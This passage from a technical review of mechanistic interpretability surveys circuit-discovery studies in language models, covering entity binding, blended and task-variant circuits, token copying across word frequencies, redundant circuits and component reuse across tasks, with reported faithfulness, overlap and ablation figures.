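Here p, l and r are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width that depends on p. The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, and the lexical and reflexive weights vary with the clause. On patched runs held out from the fitting, the formula matched the model's distribution over answers with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. A rule that always picks clause p scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing uniformly.

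That comparison overstates the case for three mechanisms, because the rule also assumes an exact position. A bell curve around p, without the lexical and reflexive terms, scored between 0.69 and 0.84. But the other mechanisms still matter. Removing the lexical term lowered similarity from 0.94 to 0.75 when the question asked for the last item in a clause, and removing the reflexive term lowered it from 0.95 to 0.69 when the question asked for the first.

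Short lists explain why earlier work missed this. With two or three clauses, as in Feng and Steinhardt's tests, almost every clause is first or last, and a tag that numbers the pairs works well. Prakash and colleagues used seven boxes, but according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, position alone predicted the model's behaviour poorly in that setting. The circuit's faithfulness of 1.00 was evidence that those heads were enough for the task, but not that they carry position.

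The mixture generalised across nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and across all ten binding tasks that the researchers ran on two of the models. But its proportions changed as the researchers put more filler text between the clauses, up to about 10,000 tokens. The lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became vaguer. The binding-ID account had held across two model families and several tasks, but those tests did not include longer lists.

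### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks to test whether a standard circuit search would reveal that a dataset involves more than one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, they used EAP-IG to find one circuit for two-number addition, one for entity binding with two boxes, and one for an equal mix of the two. Each circuit contained the top 5% of the model's edges.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
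|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal blend | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, which is good evidence that the model handles the two differently. The circuit from the blend does as well as the arithmetic circuit on arithmetic and better than the entity-binding circuit on entity binding, because it is mostly a combination of the two. Of its edges, 28% occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. There is room for both circuits because 5% of the edges in a model of this size is tens of thousands.

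Faithfulness can't detect such a combination because it measures only whether the circuit's edges are enough to produce the output. A circuit that contains two separate routes is enough for prompts that use either one. If both tasks were weighted equally, the blended circuit would average 0.81, above the usual target of 0.8, and a researcher who saw only that number could easily describe it as one mechanism.

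An average can also hide a route that the circuit leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of prompts use a route the circuit reproduces at 0.95, and the other 10% use a route it misses completely. If the model's logit differences are similar on both groups, the average is still about 0.86. A high average is therefore consistent with one mechanism, several mechanisms side by side, or a common mechanism with a rare one missing from the circuit.

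Rai and colleagues found the blending effect in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tried with EAP-IG, and every blended circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks. Edge attribution patching, a cruder gradient-based method, reproduced the effect in seven of nine combinations. With that method, the circuit from the arithmetic and entity-binding blend scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that a search can merge mechanisms without any sign of it in the score.

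### Circuits for variants of one task

A model may use different mechanisms for prompts from a single task. This is a more realistic worry than researchers accidentally mixing tasks such as addition and entity binding, so Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For entity binding, they varied the number of boxes from two to eight, the position of the queried box in a list of eight, the punctuation, and the box labels (letters or colours). They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from other variants that differed in only one respect.

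A small drop in faithfulness could come from the choice of test prompts, so the researchers estimated a noise threshold for each variant. They drew two random resamples of the variant's test prompts, scored its own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the differences. The thresholds ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6. A circuit fails to transfer if it scores lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two variants' thresholds.

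For example, when Qwen2.5-7B was asked about the eighth box, the circuit found on eighth-box prompts scored 0.93 and the first-box circuit scored 0.27, a difference far larger than the noise. The eighth-box circuit did work on questions about the first box, where it scored 1.22. (The study's text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but its full results give 0.80.)

Across three models, the 136 pairs of variants came out as follows.

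| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

Rai and colleagues acknowledge that the 86 one-way results could occur because one mechanism contains the other. A circuit for eight boxes could include everything the model needs for two boxes, plus parts that only longer lists require. In Qwen2.5-7B, the eight-box circuit did transfer to two-box prompts, while the two-box circuit scored 0.68 on eight-box prompts, compared with 1.06 for the eight-box circuit. The researchers also allow that the two mechanisms may be distinct but partly overlap. It is hard to tell these explanations apart using edge counts, because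 every circuit has the same number of edges and none can be a larger version of another.

Some one-way results may reflect the quality of the circuits more than their mechanisms. Qwen's three-box circuit scored only 0.41 on its own test prompts, while circuits for other list lengths scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on the same prompts. Every other circuit passes on these prompts because the score it has to match is so low, but the three-box circuit falls short on the prompts for every other list length. All six pairs that include it therefore count as one-way transfer. The noise threshold doesn't account for this because it reflects only variation in the test prompts, with the circuit held fixed.

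The test also does not penalize scores that are too high. The eight-box circuit scored 1.98 on two-box prompts, which counts as success even though Qwen itself gets only 68% of those prompts right.

Failure in both directions is harder to explain away, and Rai and colleagues treat it as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Four of the seven cases come from indirect object identification. Three of these, one in each model, involve replacing names with labels such as "Person X". The fourth, in Llama, involves the contrast between a third person in the story and an added filler sentence. The other three cases come from entity binding and all involve the eighth box, which is paired with the third and with the fourth in Qwen, and with the first in Llama.

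The shortfalls vary in size. In Llama, the circuits for the first and eighth boxes fell short by 39 and 18 points when each was tested on the other's box, against a threshold of 12. Qwen's eighth-box circuit fell short by 5.9 points on the fourth box, against a threshold of 5.3. The seven pairs also had the lowest edge overlap, with a median Jaccard score of 0.45, compared with 0.55 for one-way and 0.54 for two-way transfer. Structural differences of this kind may or may not imply different computations.

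These results only partly fit the three-mechanism account. In that account, position dominates at the ends of a list and other signals help in the middle, which would explain why the circuit for the eighth box differs from the one for the third or fourth. But the circuits for the first and last boxes should then be similar, and in both models they are among the least similar. Perhaps the model uses different edges to find the start and the end of a list even when it relies on position for both.

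Arithmetic and sequence completion (continuing a repeated run of tokens) had no two-way failures. For sequence completion, all nine pairs transferred in both directions, in three models. Arithmetic had two one-way failures, but both were shortfalls of about three points and count as failures only because the thresholds for that task are so low. So rewording a sum from symbols into a question made almost no difference to Llama, the only model that could do the arithmetic. Changing a prompt's surface form doesn't always bring in a new mechanism, but this evidence covers only a few kinds of change. In sequence completion, the only change was to the length of the pattern to match.

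### Grouping prompts before searching for circuits

Since a search over a whole dataset can merge mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts first, then finding a circuit for each group. Like the prompt clusters Franco and colleagues found in the indirect-object task, these groups are based on the model's internal behaviour rather than the prompts' wording. For each prompt, Rai and colleagues score every edge with EAP-IG and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress each prompt's list of edges to 20 numbers and group the prompts with k-means, a standard algorithm for clustering similar points.

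On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, for example, the method produced four clusters of indirect-object prompts and three of sequence-completion prompts. Each cluster's circuit did well on its own task and mostly scored near zero on the other. Random groups of the same sizes gave circuits that worked on both tasks, so the circuits were task-specific because of how the method grouped the prompts.

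Within a single task the results were weaker. For the seven pairs with failures in both directions, the clusters largely matched the variants. All of the indirect-object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance. But the clusters' circuits divided cleanly between the two variants in only four of the seven pairs, and random groups also showed a division in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also gave the algorithm the number of variants, because their automatic rule split these smaller datasets into too many groups.

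Rai and colleagues call the clusters hypotheses about mechanisms. A cluster shows that some prompts have similar attribution scores, and those scores are estimates of what the model uses. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters and the measure of similarity. Each proposed boundary between clusters therefore needs its own test, in which the circuit from one cluster should work on that cluster's prompts and fail on the others.

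Even a successful test would separate only mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts. In the experiments of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the positional, lexical and reflexive signals are all present on a single prompt and jointly determine the answer. Sorting prompts cannot separate these signals, and a circuit found on any one cluster could contain all three.

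## Token copying: whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

A circuit search can merge two mechanisms into one circuit. It can also return several circuits for a single mechanism, and a researcher who compares only their edges will count that mechanism several times. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for this error in token copying. They kept the task the same and changed only how common the words in the prompts were, so any difference between the circuits had to come from the words or the search.

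### Copying rare and common words

Each prompt is a string of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten filler words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The words' meanings don't help predict it, so the model has to find the earlier occurrence of the five words and copy the word that followed them.

The study covers five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each token occurs in it. They sorted tokens into four frequency bands, from low to very high, and kept 703 lowercase words in each, with the same mix of word lengths. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each model and condition, the researchers generated three independent sets of prompts and found a circuit on each set, for a total of 75 circuits.

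They used ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output and replaces the activation on one edge at a time with the activation from a corrupted prompt. It discards the edge if this changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. In the corrupted prompts, random words from the same band replaced the second occurrence of the five words. The four larger models copied the right word on at least 92.9% of prompts in every band, and each of their circuits kept at least 80% of that accuracy. Pythia-70M reached only 30% on the low band and 67% on the very high band, so its results are harder to interpret.

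The circuits look specialised when compared by their edges. In all five models, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. In the table, the strict core is the set of edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions, and the last column comes from the transfer test described below.

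| Model | Jaccard overlap, same band | Jaccard overlap, different bands | Strict core's accuracy, as a share of the full circuit's | Benefit of extra edges on other bands, relative to their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

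The difference between bands is small compared with the difference between repeated searches. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three searches on the same band. The circuits still worked about equally well on each other's prompts. Across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on a second set of prompts from its band was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on the first set. Much of the difference between two of these circuits therefore comes from which edges the search happened to keep.

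The researchers tested the edges that differ between bands by adding one band's extra edges to the strict core and measuring the accuracy gain on every band. Edges specialised for rare words should help mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, a band's extra edges raised accuracy by an average of 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by one point. The researchers define the extra edges as those that ACDC selected in only one condition, but the reported gains equal the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit in all five models. The test may therefore have added every edge in the band's circuit outside the core, and if so, the result applies to those edges as a group.

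A looser core of the edges that ACDC selected in at least three of the five conditions did almost as well as the full circuits. In the four larger models, it closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the strict core does worse in larger models because those models have more redundant routes, and ACDC keeps different ones each time. Even so, the strict core in Pythia-1.4B includes all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the target word.

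The circuits are not fully interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. That is compatible with a single mechanism, but a circuit found on common words leaves out part of what the model needs for rare ones.

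In a further test, which did not use the circuits, the researchers took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted stream at least 94% of the time, and using two prompts from the same band changed this by at most 0.4 percentage points. These figures are for the layer where the swap worked best, which was layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B and layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M. By that depth the stream may already hold the answer, as it did in the entity-binding experiments when the patch came one layer too late. The swap is therefore good evidence that the model represents the answer the same way for rare and common words, but much weaker evidence that it finds the answer the same way.

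The model's prediction settles later for low-frequency words than for high-frequency words, though the cause is unclear. When the researchers converted the residual stream into logits after every layer, the prediction settled 78% to 90% of the way through the model for low-frequency words and 61% to 72% of the way for high-frequency words.

### Keeping edges or keeping components

Such differences between circuits may or may not be visible, depending on how the researcher evaluates the circuits. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected and ablates the rest. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Suppose a circuit includes head 3.1 only because of its edge to head 8.2. In an edge-level test, head 3.1 sends its real output to head 8.2 and a corrupted output everywhere else. In a source-level test, its real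 output reaches every later component, including any that form a route to the answer that the search did not select.

Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the strict cores both ways. Source-level accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in Pythia-70M and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4B. The 85-point gap is an extreme case, because the strict core in Pythia-1.4B lacks most of what the task requires and the unlisted edges supply it. A complete circuit would have less room to improve. But a test is of little use for comparing circuits if an incomplete circuit scores almost as well as a complete one, and the researchers say most circuit studies evaluate whole components.

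Whether to test components or edges depends on the claim. A list of important heads, like the 26 in the name circuit, is a claim about components, so a component-level test suits it. When Geng and colleagues converted benchmark circuits from components to edges, they kept every outgoing edge, because copying only the listed edges could drop contributions that the original evaluation preserved. Information routing concerns which components send information to which others, so a source-level score alone cannot support a claim about it.

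### Whether the tests could find two mechanisms

Failing to find separate mechanisms means little if the tests could not have detected them, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule was to find the earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token that followed it. The other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a table of token pairs memorised in training.

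Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three of the four layers damaged only copying, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers damaged only recall from the table. This confirmed, without any circuit search, that the two rules relied on different parts of the model. The researchers then ran their full procedure on these six models. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on one rule, and the extra edges for one rule did not help with the other.

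So the procedure can detect two mechanisms when one relies on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. Mechanisms that share most of their heads, or that act together on a single prompt as in entity binding, would be harder to detect. The researchers acknowledge that their control does not cover competition between mechanisms in pretrained models.

They also repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a subject and a second noun of the opposite number. Another 75 circuits gave a similar result. On the three bands with matched word lengths, extra edges from one band helped another band 94% to 99% as much as that band's own extra edges. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did reliably better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points. Unlike in token copying, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger,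 and in four of the five models they transferred worse than the circuits for common words.

The study reports other limits. It covers one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation. For the copying test to have an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage, the advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points under resampling. It disappeared under zero ablation, but in the larger models zero ablation also destroyed nearly all the accuracy, which left little to compare. ACDC makes one decision per edge for all token positions, so two bands that used the same edge at different positions would look alike. It would also miss differences in the features that a component sends along an edge.

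### Different templates

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) conclude that different templates trigger different circuits. They scored every edge separately for each of 1,000 prompts, using their own refinement of EAP-IG, and compared the circuits by Jaccard overlap. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also varied by template in the name task and the greater-than task, and in Pythia-160M. The contrast between templates is far larger than the effect of word frequency in the copying study. Search noise can't explain it, because circuits for the same template were mostly very similar.

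From this, Wu and colleagues infer that the model uses redundant algorithms for different templates. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. But their main evidence is edge scores and overlap, the kind of evidence that proved misleading in the copying study. They do describe one functional failure, in which patching a circuit chosen to encourage plural verbs on one prompt encouraged singular verbs on another. This case shows that transfer can fail, but it doesn't establish how often that happens.

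The agreement templates may also force the model to use different routes. After "The key from the boxes", the verb agrees with "key", so an attention head has to carry information about that word to the last position. After "The boxes that the key", the next verb also agrees with "key", but the word is already at the last position. Six of the 15 sentence frames are of the second kind. A circuit for the first kind needs edges that move information between positions, while a circuit for the second may not, which could account for much of the near-zero overlap. If so, the difference in routing would be real, but it would result from the subject's position in the sentence and would not be evidence of redundant algorithms.

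High overlap between circuits may not mean that they share a mechanism, either. Wu and colleagues examined models whose training forced most weights to zero, which makes circuits smaller and might have merged the circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but so did overlap between different tasks, which reached a level comparable to the overlap between templates on one of the coding tasks. The templates may therefore share more components only because each component is used for more tasks.

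The two studies can both be right because they varied different things. Changing word frequency doesn't change where the relevant information is or where it has to go, but a new template can change both. Even for subject–verb agreement, Bayat Makou and colleagues used only one sentence frame. They also tested one mild template change in Pythia-160M by removing the ten filler words from the copying prompts. The circuits for long and short prompts had an overlap of only 0.54, but the long-prompt circuit scored 92.4% on long prompts and 88.9% on short ones. A new template can therefore alter a circuit's edges without changing the mechanism. However, some variants of entity binding fail to transfer, so each pair of templates has to be checked by running each circuit on the other's prompts.

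### Several circuits for one behaviour

A search can return different circuits for one behaviour because the model has more than one way to produce it. In an invented model, two paths, P and Q, each add 3 to a logit difference that is −1 without them. The logit difference is 5 with both paths and 2 with either alone, so the model answers correctly in all three cases. A search that removes whatever it can without changing the answer will discard P if it tests P first, and Q if it tests Q first. The two resulting circuits share no edges, and both are 100% accurate. Ablating just one path in the intact model changes no answers, so neither path is necessary.

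Under the faithfulness formula, each path alone scores (2 − (−1)) / (5 − (−1)) = 0.5, so it accounts for only half of what the model does. But if a later component needed a signal from only one path, and a second signal had no effect, each path alone would score 1.0 and we could not use faithfulness to choose between them.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to check every possibility. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, many different circuits computed XOR perfectly. A single circuit also had several valid interpretations as a sequence of logic gates. When the researchers started from candidate algorithms instead, they found two different ones that matched the network perfectly under intervention.

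This is a deeper problem than the one in the Pythia study, where different circuits apparently did the same thing. In these small networks, the standard tests did not establish which algorithm the network was running. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is only used to predict or control behaviour. Uniqueness matters more for a claim about how transformers route information, because two incompatible accounts of the routing cannot both be true.

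Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits, penalising the reuse of edges from earlier ones. For the name task, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time. The two shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, though random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had only 11 edges in common.

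On their own, those 11 edges produced the right name more than 90% of the time, and just three of them reached 86.7%. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. In the original name circuit, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. With nothing feeding its queries or keys, it should attend equally to every token, so it would lower the logit of a repeated name more than that of a name that occurs once. Counting names in this way gives the right answer, but in the intact model the head attends selectively. If this explanation is correct, the three-edge circuit solves the task by a method that the model does not use.

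Chen and colleagues also tested whether these three edges are indispensable. Removing any one of them from the intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the edges form a single chain, so cutting one should disable it. When the researchers barred the search from using all three, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they did find accurate circuits for each of the two name orders separately.

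They conclude that the alternative circuits are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. The evidence doesn't establish this, because their test sets everything outside the circuit to zero and checks only whether the right name ranks above the wrong one, much like the accuracy score in the example of P and Q. With a different search algorithm, they compared circuits found under two goals, getting the answer right and matching the model's full output distribution. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.06 for the first goal and 0.34 for the second, so some of the variety comes from requiring only the right answer. Zero ablation is also less reliable than resampling for comparing circuits on this task. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of edited versions of the name circuit, the worse version got the better faithfulness score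 in 19.5% of pairs under zero ablation and 6.1% under resampling.

More recent models show a similar effect on a smaller scale. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used questions that need two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba, then from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

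Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher, although Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects also roughly added up, as they do for P and Q. When many parts push in the same direction and the margin is small, several different sets of parts can change the answer. The groups worked on rephrased versions of their own question but had much weaker effects on other two-step questions. Even a group that reliably changes one answer is therefore poor evidence of how the model handles two-step questions in general.

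## Six tasks compared: what shared components show

The neuron groups that Yavuz found had little effect on other questions. A circuit would support a much broader claim if the model used the same parts for a different task. The first comparisons between tasks suggested that models often reuse parts this way, and researchers used them to answer the criticism that each circuit explains only the task it came from.

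### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect-object task with the Colored Objects task. A Colored Objects prompt gives one solved example, then lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the pencil's colour. GPT-2 small does this badly, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium. They used path patching to find the indirect-object circuit again in that model, then traced a circuit for Colored Objects.

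Both circuits begin with duplicate token and induction heads, which detect a repeated word (here "pencil"), and end with mover heads, which copy the answer. In the middle, the name circuit has inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. The Colored Objects circuit instead has three "content gatherer" heads, which bring information about the object in the question to the last token and so steer the mover heads towards its colour. Blocking these three heads from attending to the question reduced accuracy from about 50% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Blocking random heads in the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

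Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage and counted 32 heads across the two circuits, 25 of which (78%) appeared in both. Only the name circuit had the three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, and only the Colored Objects circuit had the three content gatherers.

They then tested whether the missing part of the name circuit would work in the other task. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts but spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one. The researchers forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when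 they changed only the negative mover.

The response of the mover heads is stronger evidence than the gain in accuracy, because the researchers needed to know the right answer to choose which colours to suppress, and the negative mover directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the name circuit. So the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works in the same way on two very different kinds of prompt. But in the unaltered model, the inhibition heads slightly hurt performance on Colored Objects. The experiment shows that GPT-2 Medium has a connection it could use for Colored Objects, but not that it does use it.

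The 78% also comes from a favourable pair of tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because its solution looked similar to that of the name task. For contrast, they traced circuits for the greater-than task and for recalling a country's capital, and the name circuit contained only 17% and 25% of their components. Those percentages count MLP blocks, though, which the name circuit could not contain because the researchers had patched only paths between attention heads when they traced it. MLP blocks make up half of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit and nine of the 16 in the capitals circuit. Even quite unrelated tasks share a fair number of attention heads, since the name circuit contains three of the nine in the greater-than circuit and four of the seven in the capitals circuit.

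Reuse of individual heads also became less common in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's output. Five heads were on both lists for GPT-2 Large and none for GPT-2 XL. Still, five of the ten name-task heads in GPT-2 XL had the same function on Colored Objects prompts, four as movers and one as a negative mover, even though they were not in the top ten for that task.

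### Shared parts in related tasks

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared three much more similar tasks, which were continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. They found that the three circuits in GPT-2 small share a set of components. Head 4.4 attends between neighbouring members of the sequence, head 7.11 passes this information to the last token, and head 9.1 attends to the most recent member and promotes the next one. MLP block 9 seems to do most of the computation that finds the next member. Removing any one of the three heads from the combined circuit reduced its performance by 28% to 73%, depending on the head and the task.

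The researchers also tested how far the sharing extends in Llama-2-7B. They ablated the heads they had found for each sequence task and gave the model seven kinds of prompt, including sequences that go up in steps of 2, 3, 10 or 100 and two-digit addition and subtraction. The model failed on 92% to 100% of the prompts, compared with 3% to 33% after they ablated random sets of components. Lan and colleagues suggest, based on these results, that sequence continuation and arithmetic share circuits. But all seven kinds of prompt involve numbers, so the results don't rule out that Llama-2-7B needs these heads for almost any text, in which case ablating them would damage arithmetic just as badly.

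In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) had more control over their tasks. They trained a small transformer on ten string operations, such as copying, reversing, or swapping the first and last items, and found a circuit of individual activations for each. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. These figures mean little without the circuits' sizes, because the largest circuit keeps 39% of the model's activations, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.24.

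Overlap was also a poor guide to transfer. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42, among the highest values in the study, but did worse on each other's tasks than many pairs that shared less. The circuit for repeating a string could copy one with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit could not repeat one. Apparent transfer sometimes came from positions where both tasks give the same output. On swapping, the copying circuit scored 0.64 for faithfulness over the whole string, but only 0.01 at the positions where the two tasks differ.

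Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits. Neither the repeating circuit nor the reversing circuit could perform "echo", which copies a string and adds its last item again, but the merged circuit did so with 78% accuracy. This is good evidence that some parts of the model combine in useful ways. However, the model had learned only these ten operations, so it was more likely to share parts between them than a general language model is to share parts between grammar and science questions.

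### Measuring consistency and specificity

A component that appears in two circuits may perform a step that both tasks share, or the model may need it for everything. Li and Subramani designed their study to distinguish these possibilities. Their six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They tested five models with two to four billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B.

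For each task, the researchers took 1,000 examples and found a separate circuit for each one, made up of the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit S is the set of nodes that appear in at least half of these. A circuit is consistent if the examples mostly use the same nodes, which Li and Subramani measure as

reuse = the average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where Cᵢ is the circuit for example i. In Llama-3.2-3B, a per-example circuit has 70 heads and MLP blocks, so a reuse of 90% would mean that 63 of them, on average, belong to the task's circuit.

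Next, they set the output of every node in S to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Because removing any large set of nodes does some harm, they also ablated a control set of random nodes from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. They define the circuit's necessity as the extra accuracy lost from ablating it rather than the control, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

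Finally, a circuit is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. For task A,

specificity gap = (drop on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without each of the other five circuits)

in percentage points of accuracy. The researchers ran all these tests for circuits of heads and MLP blocks and for circuits of MLP neurons, using both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP).

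| Units and method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are therefore highly consistent but barely specific. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but the neurons that recur across a task account for about 4% of what the model uses on any one example. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros widened all four gaps, which were still much larger for neuron circuits (36.1 and 30.7 points) than for circuits of heads and MLP blocks (1.6 and 6.9 points).

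The name task is an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. An experiment in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activations into a larger set of rarely active parts. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across name-task examples also did not hurt performance, but ablating the top features for each individual example sharply lowered the probability of the right name. The researchers conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt. If they are right, averaging over prompts can preserve what the prompts have in common and lose the part that solves the task.

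On the other tasks, feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. Their mean specificity gap in Gemma 2 2B was 28.3% of baseline accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and about zero for heads and MLP blocks.

### Another task's circuit as a control

A study of a single circuit can compare its ablation with the intact model and with random ablations. Both comparisons can overstate how much the circuit matters to its particular task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 100% on addition, 60% after a random ablation and 10% after removing the addition circuit. The necessity is (60 − 10) / 100 = 0.5, which looks convincing. But if removing the circuit for a naming task reduces the addition score to 11%, the specificity gap, or the difference between the two drops, is 90 − 89 = 1 point, so most of the damage was not specific to addition.

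The random control cannot detect this because its nodes come from outside the circuit. If some components matter for every task, attribution will include them in every circuit, and the random sets will mostly lack them. Another task's circuit is a stricter control because the same method selected its components as important to the model. Merullo and colleagues compared which components belong to different tasks' circuits, and Lan and colleagues used random ablations, but neither approach measures how much harm ablating an unrelated task's circuit would do.

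This control can mislead if removing either circuit leaves the model unable to do anything, because the gap will then be close to zero even if the circuits contain different mechanisms. A circuit that includes most of a model's MLP blocks could well have that effect. Tests with smaller circuits partly address this concern. With 5% of the components instead of 10%, most gaps were still near zero, though with only 1% the addition circuit was specific in most models.

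Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, and ablated each part separately. For this test they kept only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing the shared part did the most damage on five of the six tasks. Removing the parts exclusive to one circuit generally damaged other tasks about as much as that circuit's own task. Addition was an exception, because removing its exclusive parts eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but 25% on the other tasks. This shows that circuits at this level can contain task-specific parts and that the test can detect them.

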